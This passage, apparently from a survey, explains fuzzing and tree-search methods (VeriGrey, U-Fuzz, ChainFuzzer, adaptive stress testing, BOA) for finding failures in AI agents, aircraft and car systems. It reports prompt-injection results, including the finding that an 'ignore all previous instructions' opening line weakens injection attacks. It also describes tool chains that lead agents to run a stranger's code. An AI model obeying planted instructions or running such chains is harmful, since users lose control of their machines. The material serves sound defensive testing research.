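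To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues switched off each part of VeriGrey in turn. Together with the baseline, the results with GPT-4.1 roughly fill a two-by-two table:

| | Plain rewriting | Task-aware rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 37.7% | 59.6% |
| Tool-call feedback | 44.0% | 70.7% |

VeriGrey's score fell by 11.1 points without feedback. It fell by a reported 25.8 points without task-aware rewriting, although the two scores in the table differ by 26.7. So most of the improvement came from making better variants, and less came from choosing which ones to keep. SGFuzz also lacked good variants in chess, where its signal was of little use because the fuzzer rarely produced a legal move.

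Feedback mattered more on hard tasks, which need more steps or more sensitive actions. Without it, the score fell by 21.7 points on hard tasks, from 43.3% to 21.6%, and by 9.0 points on easy ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that favouring new sequences of calls tends to favour long ones. In the arithmetic of the customer-record example, too, feedback saves far more runs when there are more steps to get right. The paper reports no repeated campaigns or error bars, so it is hard to say how much these figures would vary between tests.

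A better search can also change what a tester concludes about a defence. One common defence repeats the user's original request after every tool result, to keep the agent on its task. On a random third of the benchmark, the defence cut the baseline's score from 41.2% to 17.4%, so a tester who ran only the baseline might have called it a success. But VeriGrey's score fell only from 69.7% to 65.2%.

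All three models in the main experiment date from 2025. Zhang and colleagues also tested real products, including Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. They set ten harmful tasks and allowed about ten runs for each. VeriGrey got the agent to carry out nine of the tasks, and the baseline six. On the five hardest, VeriGrey succeeded four times and the baseline once. In one of these hard tasks, the agent twice tried to do what the message asked and failed. Each attempt used a command that VeriGrey had not recorded before, and a later variant of the message succeeded. A judge that reports only success or failure would have treated those two attempts like any other failure.

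VeriGrey also tested OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can install add-ons written by strangers, using ten add-ons with malicious instructions. Unmodified, only one made the assistant misbehave. With up to 20 runs per add-on, VeriGrey found a variant that worked for all ten when the assistant ran on Kimi K2.5, for nine on Claude Opus 4.6 and for eight on GPT-5.2. The test had no baseline, so it does not show how much of the success came from the feedback.

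### Fuzzing an agent's memory

Fuzzing can also look for failures that involve no attacker. Many agents store facts from earlier conversations and look them up later. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) presented U-Fuzz, which looks for cases where the stored facts are correct but the agent uses them wrongly. For example, an agent may have stored that Emma lives in Chicago and later that she has moved to Seattle. When someone asks where Emma lives, the lookup may still rank Chicago first.

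A starting input in U-Fuzz consists of a snapshot of the memory and a question. The fuzzer changes only one of the two. It can reword the question, or replace it with one about a different stored fact or about something the memory does not contain. It can also update or delete a fact in the memory, or change a fact unrelated to the question. Before running a variant, U-Fuzz checks that the change was made as intended, for instance that a reworded question still means the same thing.

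Because U-Fuzz makes a known change, the expected effect on the agent's behaviour is also known. Rewording a question should not change the answer. If a fact is updated, the agent should use the new value, and if it is deleted, the agent should have no answer unless another record supports one. The judge compares the original run with the variant and reports a failure if the agent's behaviour does not match the expectation.

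U-Fuzz uses the ranked list of memory entries that the agent retrieved as its feedback signal. It keeps a variant if the list contains an entry that the search has not reached before, or if the list as a whole is new. When a reworded question changes the ranking a lot, U-Fuzz gives that variant priority. It never uses the judge's verdict to decide what to try next, so a mistaken verdict cannot misdirect the search.

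Meng and colleagues tested four memory systems on LoCoMo, a benchmark of very long conversations. Every method had 8,000 executions, and they repeated the experiment three times. The table gives the average number of distinct failures. "New entries only" is a simpler fuzzer that keeps a variant only if it reaches a new memory entry:

| Memory system | Random mutation | New entries only | U-Fuzz |
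|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 12.7 | 27.7 | 45.3 |
| A-Mem | 21.7 | 31.3 | 73.3 |
| Graphiti | 18.7 | 30.3 | 62.0 |
| MemOS | 15.0 | 30.0 | 53.7 |

The simpler fuzzer reached about as much of the memory as U-Fuzz did. On Mem0 it reached 59% of the entries, compared with 62% for U-Fuzz. On Graphiti it reached slightly more, 47% compared with 46%, but found only half as many failures. Reaching an entry once shows that the agent can find it, but not that it will find it again when someone words the question differently or the memory changes. As with the chess program, two searches can have similar coverage and still differ greatly in what they find.

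Asking a language model to predict which variants would cause failures was less reliable than watching what the memory system did. The prediction method found 23.3 failures on Mem0, fewer than the simpler fuzzer. On A-Mem it found 35.7, slightly more than the simpler fuzzer but less than half of U-Fuzz's total.

U-Fuzz also found different failures by changing questions than by changing memory. On Mem0, it found 33.0 failures with question changes alone and 27.0 with memory changes alone. On Graphiti, which stores facts as a network of connections, it found more with memory changes (51.3) than with question changes (39.7). Question changes found failures faster at first but stopped finding new ones sooner.

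U-Fuzz can work without access to the ranked list. When Meng and colleagues withheld it, the fuzzer grouped the agent's final answers by similarity and kept variants whose answers did not fit any earlier group. It still found more failures than random mutation, but it could no longer distinguish between retrieving the wrong fact and misusing the right one. Working without the list is useful for testing commercial agents, which often expose little more than their answers.

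The experiments test only one part of what an agent does, which is answering questions from memory. Each execution is much shorter than a run with dozens of tool calls, and few testers could do 8,000 runs of that length.

### Working backwards from a dangerous tool

VeriGrey and U-Fuzz reward anything new and do not aim for a particular sequence of steps. In *ChainFuzzer* (March 2026), Wu, Nan and colleagues start with a possible failure and work backwards. They look for harm caused by a combination of tools. For example, an agent might search the web for a fix, download a file, save it and run it. Each step is reasonable, but together they let a stranger's code run on the user's computer.

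ChainFuzzer reads the code of each tool to find those that pass their inputs to a risky operation, such as running a command or querying a database. It then looks for other tools that could supply those inputs, directly or through a file or database they share. A language model removes chains of tools that no sensible task would use. In 20 popular open-source agent applications with a total of 998 tools, ChainFuzzer found 199 risky tools and 2,388 possible chains.

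Wu and colleagues checked 200 of these chains by hand and found that every link was correct in 91.5% of them. The agent may still not follow a correct chain, because it decides which tools to call. ChainFuzzer therefore writes a request that should lead the agent through the chain, runs the agent, and compares its trajectory with the plan. If the agent departs from the plan, for example because a file did not exist yet or because it skipped a step or stopped to ask for permission, ChainFuzzer changes the part of the request that caused the problem, keeps as much as possible of what worked, and tries again. It accepts a request once the agent has followed the whole chain in five runs in a row.

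This closely resembles the 17-run search. ChainFuzzer can use the target chain to see which steps were right, keep them, and work on the rest. It also has an advantage over that search, because the trajectory often shows why a step went wrong, so ChainFuzzer does not redraw the step blindly.

On the 200 sampled chains, the agent followed the first version of the request 27.05% of the time and the repaired version 95.45% of the time. The share of requests that worked five times in a row rose from 9.5% to 92.5%.

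Across the 20 applications, ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, and 302 of them needed more than one tool. Only one application had none. The study took 68 hours, 236,000 tool calls and 120.8 million tokens, or about three vulnerabilities per million tokens. When Wu and colleagues removed the step that repairs requests, the total fell from 365 to 96. Without the step that finds chains, it fell to 63, the number of vulnerabilities that involve a single tool.

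These tests show that ChainFuzzer needs its parts, but not that it beats other methods, because Wu and colleagues did not compare it with random testing or other fuzzers. Random testing would probably do badly, since an agent with 50 tools has 125,000 possible sequences of three calls. ChainFuzzer also needs the tools' source code and a list of risky operations. It would not have found the wrong deletion in the customer-record example, where the delete tool works correctly but the agent chooses the wrong record.

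### New by chance

Fuzzers were designed for programs that usually do the same thing when they get the same input, and agents often do not. The two Django runs that Bjarnason and colleagues examined began identically but later made different tool calls. If this happened during a fuzzing campaign, VeriGrey would detect a new sequence of calls and keep the latest message, even if the message had not caused the new sequence. It would then use more runs to test variants of that message.

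AFL guards against this by running each input it adds to the queue several more times and checking whether the path through the code changes. For an ordinary program, the extra runs take almost no time. For an agent, running every variant five times would reduce a campaign of 100 runs to 20 variants. Repeating only the variants that look new would take fewer runs. If one variant in ten looked new and the fuzzer ran each of those four more times, 100 runs would cover about 71 variants.

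A fuzzer can also come close but fail because the agent never takes one necessary step. In the Gemini CLI test, both VeriGrey and the baseline failed at one of the ten harmful tasks, which was to make the computer download and run a program at regular intervals. The agent often tried to comply with VeriGrey's messages, and in one case it downloaded and ran the program. But to schedule the program, it first needed to install a missing tool. It could have done so, but no message led it to try. ChainFuzzer's repair step looks for such missing preconditions and adds them to the request, but this is possible only because ChainFuzzer has already selected a particular chain to test.

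## The case for tree search

A fuzzer usually decides whether to keep an input after running it once, so one lucky run can mislead the search. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead averages the scores of the runs that followed each choice, updates those averages after every run, and gives more runs to the choices with better averages. With a good score to guide it, MCTS has found failures in aircraft software that random testing missed in the same computing time, but it loses much of this advantage without such a score.

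MCTS comes from programs that play board games. A chess program can judge an unfinished game fairly well with a formula, but as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, researchers did not find an efficient one for Go. MCTS needs no such formula because it plays from a position to the end of the game many times and averages the results. Similarly, nobody has a formula for how dangerous it is when an agent receives a search result that was cut short, but a tester can finish the run in several ways and see how often it goes badly.

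### The four steps

Each node in the tree represents the choices made so far, and each branch represents one possible next choice. In the customer-record example, the root is the start of the run. Five branches lead from it, one for each form of the first response, and each leads to a node with five branches of its own. After four responses there are 625 end points.

MCTS does not build the whole tree at once. It usually adds one node per run, in four steps:

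1. Selection: start at the root and follow the branch with the highest priority, then do the same at the next node, until you reach a node with an untried branch.
2. Expansion: take an untried branch and add a node at the end of it.
3. Rollout: continue the run from the new node to its end, usually with random choices.
4. Updating, also called backpropagation: score the finished run, and include that score in the average of every node the run passed through in the tree.

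Suppose the search selects a first response that is cut short and adds a node for an error as the second. It then draws the last two responses at random and runs the agent. If the run scores 0.5, the search includes that score in the averages for both the error and the cut-short response before it, although neither caused the outcome alone.

A rollout is random testing from a chosen starting point, so MCTS does almost the same thing as random testing while the tree has few nodes. Later, the tree grows deep where scores are high and stays shallow elsewhere. The four steps do not depend on what the choices are. For example, *LLM-Based Test Case Generation in DBMS through Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses them to write tests for databases.

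### How the search picks a branch

Following the best average every time would be a mistake, because a good branch may have had bad luck in its first few runs. The usual rule, which Kocsis and Szepesvári published in 2006, adds a bonus for branches that have had few visits. The search picks the branch with the highest value of

$$Q+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

Here *Q* is the branch's average score, *n* is the number of times the search has taken that branch, and *N* is the number of times it has visited the node where the branch starts. The tester sets *c*, which controls the size of the bonus.

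Suppose a node has had 20 visits, divided among three branches:

| Branch | Visits | Average score | Value with *c* = 1 | Value with *c* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Second | 5 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Third | 3 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.20 |

With *c* = 1, the search picks the third branch, which has the worst average but only three visits. If the next run scores 0, the third branch's value drops to 0.95 and the search then picks the second branch, at 0.98. With *c* = 0.1, the bonus is too small to matter and the search picks the first branch.

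The right *c* depends on the scale of the scores. If all the scores in the table were a hundred times larger, *c* would have to be a hundred times larger to produce the same choices. A tester who doesn't know in advance how widely scores will vary has to guess or use some runs to find out. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses a similar rule to look for language-model failures, with each branch's observed failure rate as its score.

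### The customer record as a tree

The scores matter more than anything else in the method. Suppose the tester scores a run 1 if the agent deletes the wrong record and 0 otherwise. Until the first failure, every average is 0, so branches differ only in their bonus and the search always takes the one with the fewest visits. It therefore covers the tree evenly and needs about 375 runs on average to find the fatal combination. Random testing needs 625. Working through a shuffled list needs only 313, because the search's rollouts repeat some combinations and the list does not.

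Now suppose that, as in the fuzzing example, the tester can see how many responses in a row were right, counting from the first. The score is that number divided by four. With *c* = 0.1, the search spends its first five runs trying each form of the first response. The right one scores at least 0.25 and the others score 0, so the next five runs all start with the right one and try each form of the second response. The search continues down the tree this way, finding the failure in 16.5 runs on average and at most 20.

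The fuzzing search took 17 runs on average, but it needed 34 for a 95% chance of success because it could draw the same wrong response again and again. The tree prevents this by recording what the search has already tried. (With *c* = 1, the bonus would outweigh score differences of 0.25, and the search would spread its runs much more evenly.)

Averages also help when the agent is unpredictable. If a wrong response scores 0.25 once by chance and then 0 in the next four runs, its average falls to 0.05. If the right response leaves a visible trace in only half of its runs, its average drops but stays above those of the wrong responses. A fuzzer that judged each input on one run could keep the wrong response and discard the right one. The disadvantage of averages is that they need repeated runs.

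### When there are too many branches

Five forms of response make a small tree, but a real tool result could be almost any text, and a simulated pilot could turn at any rate. If the search took a new branch at every visit, each branch's average would come from a single run.

Progressive widening limits the number of branches. The search may add a branch to a node only while the node has fewer than

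$$kN^{\alpha}$$

branches, where *N* is again the number of visits to the node, and the tester sets *k* and *α*. Otherwise, it has to choose among the branches already there. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used *k* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.85 to test aircraft software. These values allow about 25 branches after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000.

Even so, 2,000 visits spread over 320 branches is only about six each, and a node with six visits can have only two or three branches. The tree stays shallow unless a few branches get most of the visits. In a 50-step simulation, most of the choices will come from random rollouts. Lee and colleagues expected the best run to come from a rollout, so their program saves that run separately.

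*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes two other ways to limit the tree. One project replaced a continuous range of disturbances with a few representative values. In another, each branch stood for a region of values, and a separate optimiser looked for the best value in that region. A tester could similarly limit an agent's tree to a few types of fault, as the customer-record example does, but would then miss any failure that depends on the exact wording of a response.

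### Looking for the likeliest failure

A tester with full control over the surroundings can almost always make a system fail. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid that collision, so the designer learns very little from it. Adaptive stress testing (AST) therefore searches for the path to failure that is most likely under a model of how the surroundings normally behave.

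Let *x<sub>t</sub>* be the disturbance at step *t*, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's decision to turn, and let *s<sub>t</sub>* be the state of the simulation at that step. The model gives each disturbance a probability *p*(*x<sub>t</sub>* | *s<sub>t</sub>*), or a probability density if it can take any value in a range. If *E* is the set of failures and *T* is the last step, AST tries to find

$$\max_{x_0,\ldots,x_{T-1}}\;\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_T\in E$$

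To use this in a tree search, Lee and colleagues turn it into a reward that the search collects as the run goes along:

$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without a failure}\\ \log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

The failure bonus *R<sub>E</sub>* is zero or more. The miss distance *d* measures how close a safe run came to failure, for example the smallest distance between two aircraft. The last line uses log probabilities because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

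In the customer record example, suppose as before that each response is correct about 87% of the time and each fault occurs 3.2% of the time. In natural logarithms, a correct response adds −0.14 to the score and a fault adds −3.44. The four responses in an ordinary run add up to −0.55, and the four in the fatal run add up to −13.77. A failure must therefore be worth at least 13.2 points more than a safe ending, or the safe run will score higher.

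If the gap is large enough, every failure outranks every safe run. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) sets out this order, in which even a highly unlikely failure scores better than a run without one. Likelihood alone determines the ranking only among failures, where likelier paths score better. How well that likelihood reflects real risk depends on the model used to compute it.

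Many simulators do not expose their internal state, and some contain compiled software that the tester cannot inspect. Lee and colleagues therefore let the search choose a random seed at each step, which the simulator uses to draw a disturbance from its own model. If the search picks seeds uniformly at random, as it does in rollouts, the disturbances occur with their normal probabilities. Each node in the tree is a list of seeds, and the search can return to a node by replaying its list if the simulator is repeatable.

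This makes AST easy to attach to existing software, but the search loses some control. Neighbouring seeds may produce completely different disturbances, so the search cannot slightly weaken a promising gust of wind and can only try another seed.

### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee, Kochenderfer and Mengshoel first applied AST with MCTS to ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, in 2015. The fuller 2018 study also tested prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing. The system tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too near. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

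For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting situations from a statistical model based on radar data from US airspace. They ran a separate search from each one, with 2,000 runs of up to 50 steps. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction from ACAS X. The simulated pilots always obeyed instructions, but took five seconds to respond to the first and three seconds for later ones.

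The search found near-collisions in 18 of the 100 encounters. In a second test, with three aircraft flying towards the same point and 1,000 runs per search, it found them in 25 of 100. These are not failure rates, because each search tried up to 2,000 ways to make one encounter go wrong. In the remaining encounters, the search may have missed a near-collision, or there may have been none to find.

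Lee and colleagues also compared MCTS with direct sampling, their name for random testing, on 100 encounters between two aircraft. They gave both methods the same time on the same laptop, so the comparison included the time MCTS spends managing its tree. MCTS found more near-collisions when given more time. Direct sampling found none at any time limit they tried.

This is good evidence for tree search, although the aircraft problem suits it unusually well. The search can use the miss distance, which is the smallest distance between the aircraft during a run, to rank safe runs by how close they came to a collision. An agent about to delete the wrong record gives no such measurement unless the tester can construct one from its tool calls or working notes. Simulated flights also take far less compute than agent runs. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 426,000 tokens per agent run, so one search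 of 2,000 runs would take about 850 million tokens, and 100 searches would take about 85 billion.

Some of the near-collisions were more informative for the developers than others. In some, a pilot flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft just before the two passed. Lee and colleagues considered these even rarer in reality than in their model, because the simulator left out the earlier warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic.

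A case with three aircraft was more useful. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. With three aircraft, each could receive conflicting messages from the other two, and ACAS X told all three to fly at the same climb rate. They kept converging without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it, which suggests that the search can find real design faults and not only strange flying.

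### Finding failures that another system avoids

A developer replacing one system with another may want to know where the new one does worse. Differential adaptive stress testing runs two simulations, one with the system under test and one with a baseline. Both use the same random seeds, so they get the same disturbances until the systems behave differently. The reward is higher when the system under test fails and the baseline stays far from failure, and it also includes the sum of the log-likelihoods of both paths.

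Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was due to replace. They ran searches from 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best paths from each, or 27,000 in all. In 28 of these paths, ACAS X had a near-collision that TCAS avoided. They then searched for the opposite result and found 39 of 27,000 paths in which TCAS had a near-collision that ACAS X avoided.

The path counts exaggerate the evidence, since the ten best paths from one search may be very similar. The 28 paths came from 10 starting situations and the 39 from 22. If the two systems were equally likely to have such cases, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about 5% of the time. The direction of the difference does agree with much larger random-sampling tests, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54%.

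The random samples measured which system was safer, and the differential search showed how each one failed. TCAS sometimes told two aircraft to cross in altitude and then reversed its instructions shortly before they did. In one case, the aircraft crossed three times before they nearly collided. ACAS X sometimes warned pilots later than TCAS did, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing very fast. A developer who gives an agent a new model could use differential search to look for tasks that only the new version gets dangerously wrong.

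### Thousands of failures with few differences

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested software that turns a flight plan into a detailed path for an aircraft. The search chose the winds and up to 12 waypoints for a flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The software failed when the length it gave for a turn did not match the turn's angle and radius.

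They compared MCTS with three other methods. One was direct sampling, and another took routes at random from an existing navigation database. The third, called the cross-entropy method, draws a batch of inputs, keeps the ones that came closest to failure, adjusts its distribution to produce more like them, and repeats. Each method had 5,000 runs:

| Method | Failures | Run with the first failure |
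|---|---|---|
| Navigation database | 0 | None |
| Direct sampling | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| MCTS | 4,394 | 61 |

MCTS found nearly 900 times as many failures as direct sampling, but this overstates its advantage because most of the gap comes from MCTS returning to branches where it has already found failures. Moss and colleagues note that some of the failures differ only slightly. They also had the search reuse its best choice so far halfway through each rollout, which made repetition more likely. Many of the failures had the same cause, two identical waypoints in a row.

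The number of runs before the first failure is a fairer measure of discovery, but here it comes from a single trial. Direct sampling found a failure about once in 1,000 runs, so it would find one within 61 runs about 6% of the time. The result therefore favours MCTS, but much less strongly than 4,394 against 5 does. MCTS also found some failures that the other methods missed, in which the waypoints were close together but not identical.

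Moss and colleagues also changed the reward to score more severe failures higher, so their search did not look only for the likeliest failure. Either kind of reward can make a search concentrate on one fault. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) criticises AST and similar methods for often settling on one failure, perhaps the likeliest or the worst, and leaving others unexplored. Thousands of examples of one fault may help a developer understand it, but they give little indication of how many other faults there are.

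### Searching without a miss distance

Both aviation studies gave the search a miss distance. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, tested a search without one. They simulated a self-driving car approaching a crosswalk while a pedestrian crossed. The search controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors, and a collision counted as a failure.

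They compared MCTS with two other methods. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to choose disturbances that earn a high reward. Go-explore keeps a collection of points that it has already reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. Each method had 100 rounds of search:

| Scenario | Miss distance | Steps | MCTS | Deep reinforcement learning | Go-explore |
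|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | 50 | Found collisions | Found collisions | Found collisions |
| Medium | No | 50 | Found collisions | Found none | Found collisions |
| Hard | No | 100 | Found none | Found none | Found collisions |

In the easy scenario, Koren and Kochenderfer also moved the pedestrian to a place where the most ordinary behaviour leads to a collision, so that scenario does not isolate the effect of the miss distance. The medium and hard scenarios make a cleaner comparison because they have the same starting positions and both last five seconds. The hard one divides that time into twice as many steps, which gave MCTS 100 choices to get right instead of 50, and it found nothing. An agent's task may have fewer steps, but each response has many more possible forms than the six numbers the search chose at each step here.

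Without a miss distance, the rest of the reward can even lead the search away from failure. A well-designed system fails only after several unlikely events, and AST subtracts points for each of them. In the customer-record example, suppose AST also subtracts 20 points whenever a run ends safely. A run with four correct responses then scores −20.5. The score falls to −23.9 with one of the fatal faults, −27.2 with two and −30.5 with three, and rises to −13.8 only when all four occur.

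### How slowly the search can recover

Given unlimited runs, MCTS keeps returning to every branch, because a branch's bonus grows while it is neglected. But returning to a branch may take too long to be useful. Coquelin and Munos (2007) demonstrated this in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* with a tree where good early results mislead the search.

In a version with ten steps, the search can stop or continue at each step. A run scores 0.9 if it stops at the first step, 0.8 at the second, and so on down to 0 at the tenth. If it continues all ten times, it scores 1. There are only 11 outcomes, so trying each one once would find the best in 11 runs. But a search that follows averages favors stopping at the first step, because that scores 0.9 and every run that continued has so far scored 0.8 or less.

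The search will continue only when the bonus makes up for this difference. In a tree with *D* steps, the difference is at least 1/*D*. Coquelin and Munos use the selection rule with *c* equal to the square root of 2, so the search continues only if

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}\ge\frac{1}{D},\quad\text{which means}\quad n\le 2D^2\ln N$$

Here *N* is the number of runs that have reached a step and *n* is the number that continued past it. Since *n* can grow only as fast as the logarithm of *N*, very few of the runs that reach a step go on to the next, and the same happens there. In deep trees, the number of runs needed to reach the best outcome therefore grows like a stack of exponentials that gets taller as the tree gets deeper. Checking every path in a tree of depth *D* takes about 2<sup>*D*</sup> runs, which is far fewer, though still enormous when *D* is large.

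*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the original proof and confirms the general result. It also shows that the selection rule used by AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, can do very badly on the same kind of tree, although its bound is less extreme.

A typical search should not go this badly, because Coquelin and Munos designed the tree to be as misleading as possible. Orseau and Munos also point out that a search could avoid the problem by never repeating a path that has already ended. This works if the same choices always give the same result. But an unpredictable agent may fail on a path that ended safely before, so the search cannot rule that path out.

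The customer-record scores in the last example similarly fall with each step towards the failure and rise only at the end. A miss distance can prevent this by making the score improve along the way, as it did in the aircraft tests.

Coquelin and Munos also propose a safer rule, with a much larger bonus near the root. It avoids the worst delays, but the time it spends dividing runs almost equally between good and bad branches grows exponentially with the tree's depth. A tester has to choose between following good early results quickly and being less vulnerable to misleading ones.

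### Likelier failures from a neural network

Even when MCTS finds a failure, it may not find the likeliest one. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, compared it with deep reinforcement learning in three crosswalk scenarios. Both methods had a miss distance and both found collisions in every scenario. The table gives the score of each method's collision, where a score closer to zero means a likelier path:

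| Scenario | MCTS | MCTS without sensor errors | Deep reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, first starting point | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, second starting point | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | −161 | −104 | −52 |

Much of the difference came from small sensor errors that did not contribute to the collision but made the path less likely. MCTS could not easily remove them because a single random seed set all the disturbances in a step, so changing the sensor errors also changed the pedestrian's movement. Even when Koren and colleagues recalculated the MCTS scores as if there had been no sensor errors, deep reinforcement learning did better in all three scenarios.

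However, the neural network received the pedestrians' positions and speeds relative to the car, whereas MCTS knew only which random seeds it had used. The comparison shows that a method with access to the state can find likelier failures, but not how much of the improvement came from the method rather than the extra information.

It is also hard to compare how much simulation MCTS and deep reinforcement learning need. Koren and colleagues write that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% as many simulation steps as MCTS, but their figures for the second scenario are 800,000 steps against 1.85 million, or 43%. They calculated the MCTS figures by multiplying the average by 100, to represent the repeated searches they thought necessary for confidence in the result. A single MCTS search took about 4.9 million steps to find a collision in the first scenario, 18,500 in the second and 16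 million in the third. Deep reinforcement learning took between 800,000 and 1 million in each, so it needed fewer steps than a single MCTS search in the first and third scenarios and far more in the second.

A tester can also use both methods together. In their 2020 study, Koren and Kochenderfer took the collisions each method had found and used deep reinforcement learning to look for more likely versions of them. The network first trained from a point near the end of a known collision, then from earlier and earlier points until it was choosing the whole path. This improved the result every time. In the medium scenario, where deep reinforcement learning had found no collisions on its own, the most likely collision came from improving one that MCTS had found.

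## Tree search applied to language-model agents

In the aircraft and driving tests, each node of the tree represented one moment in a simulated encounter. Researchers who apply tree search to language models have used nodes to represent other things, such as text an agent might write, changes to the information it receives, its settings, or one version of a hostile message. Several of these methods are called Monte Carlo tree search or use part of the technique, but they can find quite different failures.

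The customer-record agent fails only when it receives incorrect responses, so searching its possible outputs would find nothing while those responses stayed correct. But if an agent misbehaves once in a thousand runs under ordinary conditions, breaking its tools may not reveal the failure, and the tester has to search the agent's possible outputs.

### Text the agent might have written

BOA, a program that Lin and colleagues published in May 2026 to argue for "search, not sampling", builds a tree of the agent's possible outputs. It requires the probability of each token, so in practice the tester needs the model itself, not just a service that returns text.

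A model gives some probability to a vast number of texts, so the search needs a cut-off. A fixed one would not work, because the probability of a text shrinks with every token. BOA therefore compares each text with others of the same length. Let *L<sub>n</sub>* be the average probability of the first *n* tokens when the model writes as it normally does. BOA considers a trajectory of *n* tokens only if its probability is at least

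$$\tau(n)=\varepsilon L_n$$

The tester chooses *ε*, usually far below 1. Only the model's own tokens count towards *n* and the probability.

Suppose the model writes one token with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1 at every step. For ten tokens, *L<sub>n</sub>* is (0.9² + 0.1²)<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.137. With *ε* = 0.01, the threshold is 0.00137. A text with two of the unlikely tokens has a probability of 0.0043 and stays in the search, while a text with three has a probability of 0.0005 and drops out. About 93% of the model's ordinary outputs would meet the threshold.

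The same threshold rejects most ordinary outputs when texts are long, because a few very likely texts dominate the average *L<sub>n</sub>*. For 100 tokens, it allows at most six unlikely tokens, but an ordinary output contains ten on average, so only about 12% of ordinary outputs would pass. To cover most of what an agent does over a long run, a tester would need a much smaller *ε*.

The safety score is the share of the probability within the threshold that belongs to safe trajectories:

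$$S=\frac{\text{total probability of safe trajectories within the threshold}}{\text{total probability of all trajectories within the threshold}}$$

BOA cannot list all these trajectories, so it estimates the score from those it explores. This is one reason not to interpret the score directly as a probability of harm in use.

The search works at two levels. Within one turn (everything the model writes before the next tool result), BOA adds text in four-token chunks and tries up to ten different chunks at each point. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin et al., 2025) describes an earlier version for single answers that added one token at a time. An agent may write hundreds of tokens before it calls a tool, so searching one token at a time would use up the budget before anything happened in the environment.

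BOA scores an unfinished text by generating five 100-token continuations and having a language model judge them. Near the start of a turn, it explores many different openings. Beyond a set depth, it prioritizes the branches that look least safe. After exploring a turn, it samples some of the finished outputs, carries out their tool calls and starts a new tree from each result. It works through these later turns level by level and drops branches that have become too unlikely. Each node's score is the average of the scores below it, weighted by probability.

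Like MCTS, BOA uses rollouts and passes scores back up the tree, but it is not MCTS because it has no bonus for neglected branches. It prioritizes branches by their depth and how unsafe they look, so it may run out of time before it reaches the end of a dangerous trajectory that looks safe until the last step.

### What BOA found, and at what cost

Lin and colleagues tested four open models from 2024 on tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark of situations in which an agent can do harm. They first ran each model once per prompt with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Then they picked some prompts on which all four models had behaved safely, some on which all four had behaved unsafely, and some with mixed results. They report 72 prompts, but they describe selecting six from each of eight risk categories, which would make 48. BOA had up to 600 seconds for each prompt.

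Qwen2.5 32B had the highest average score, 0.53, followed closely by Llama-3.1 70B at 0.52. On the prompts with mixed results, Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.55 and Llama-3.1 8B scored 0.18. Lin and colleagues chose the prompts by their greedy results, and a different mix of prompts would change the averages. The averages are therefore more useful for comparing models than for judging how safe any one model is.

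The scores can also show differences between defences and attacks that a yes-or-no verdict might hide. In seven cases, an attacker had planted an instruction in text that the agent would read. Telling Llama-3.1 8B explicitly not to trust outside instructions raised its score from 0.40 to 0.83, but a general safety reminder lowered it to 0.33. Deleting the attacker's opening line, which told the agent to ignore all previous instructions, made the attack stronger against all four models. Qwen2.5 14B's score fell from 0.42 to 0.09. Lin and colleagues suggest that safety training has taught models to recognise such lines. With only seven cases, though, one unusual case could account for a difference as small as that between 0.40 and 0.33.

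The cost varied greatly between models:

| Model | Tokens per prompt | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 92,900 | 358 seconds |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6,700 | 122 seconds |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12,800 | 139 seconds |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1,100 | 190 seconds |

Llama-3.1 8B used so many tokens because it often wrote invalid tool calls and then tried again. The 70B model's figure of 1,100 tokens is surprisingly low. BOA generates five 100-token continuations for each node it scores, so 1,100 tokens would cover only about two nodes. Either the count leaves out the continuations or the search on that model was very small.

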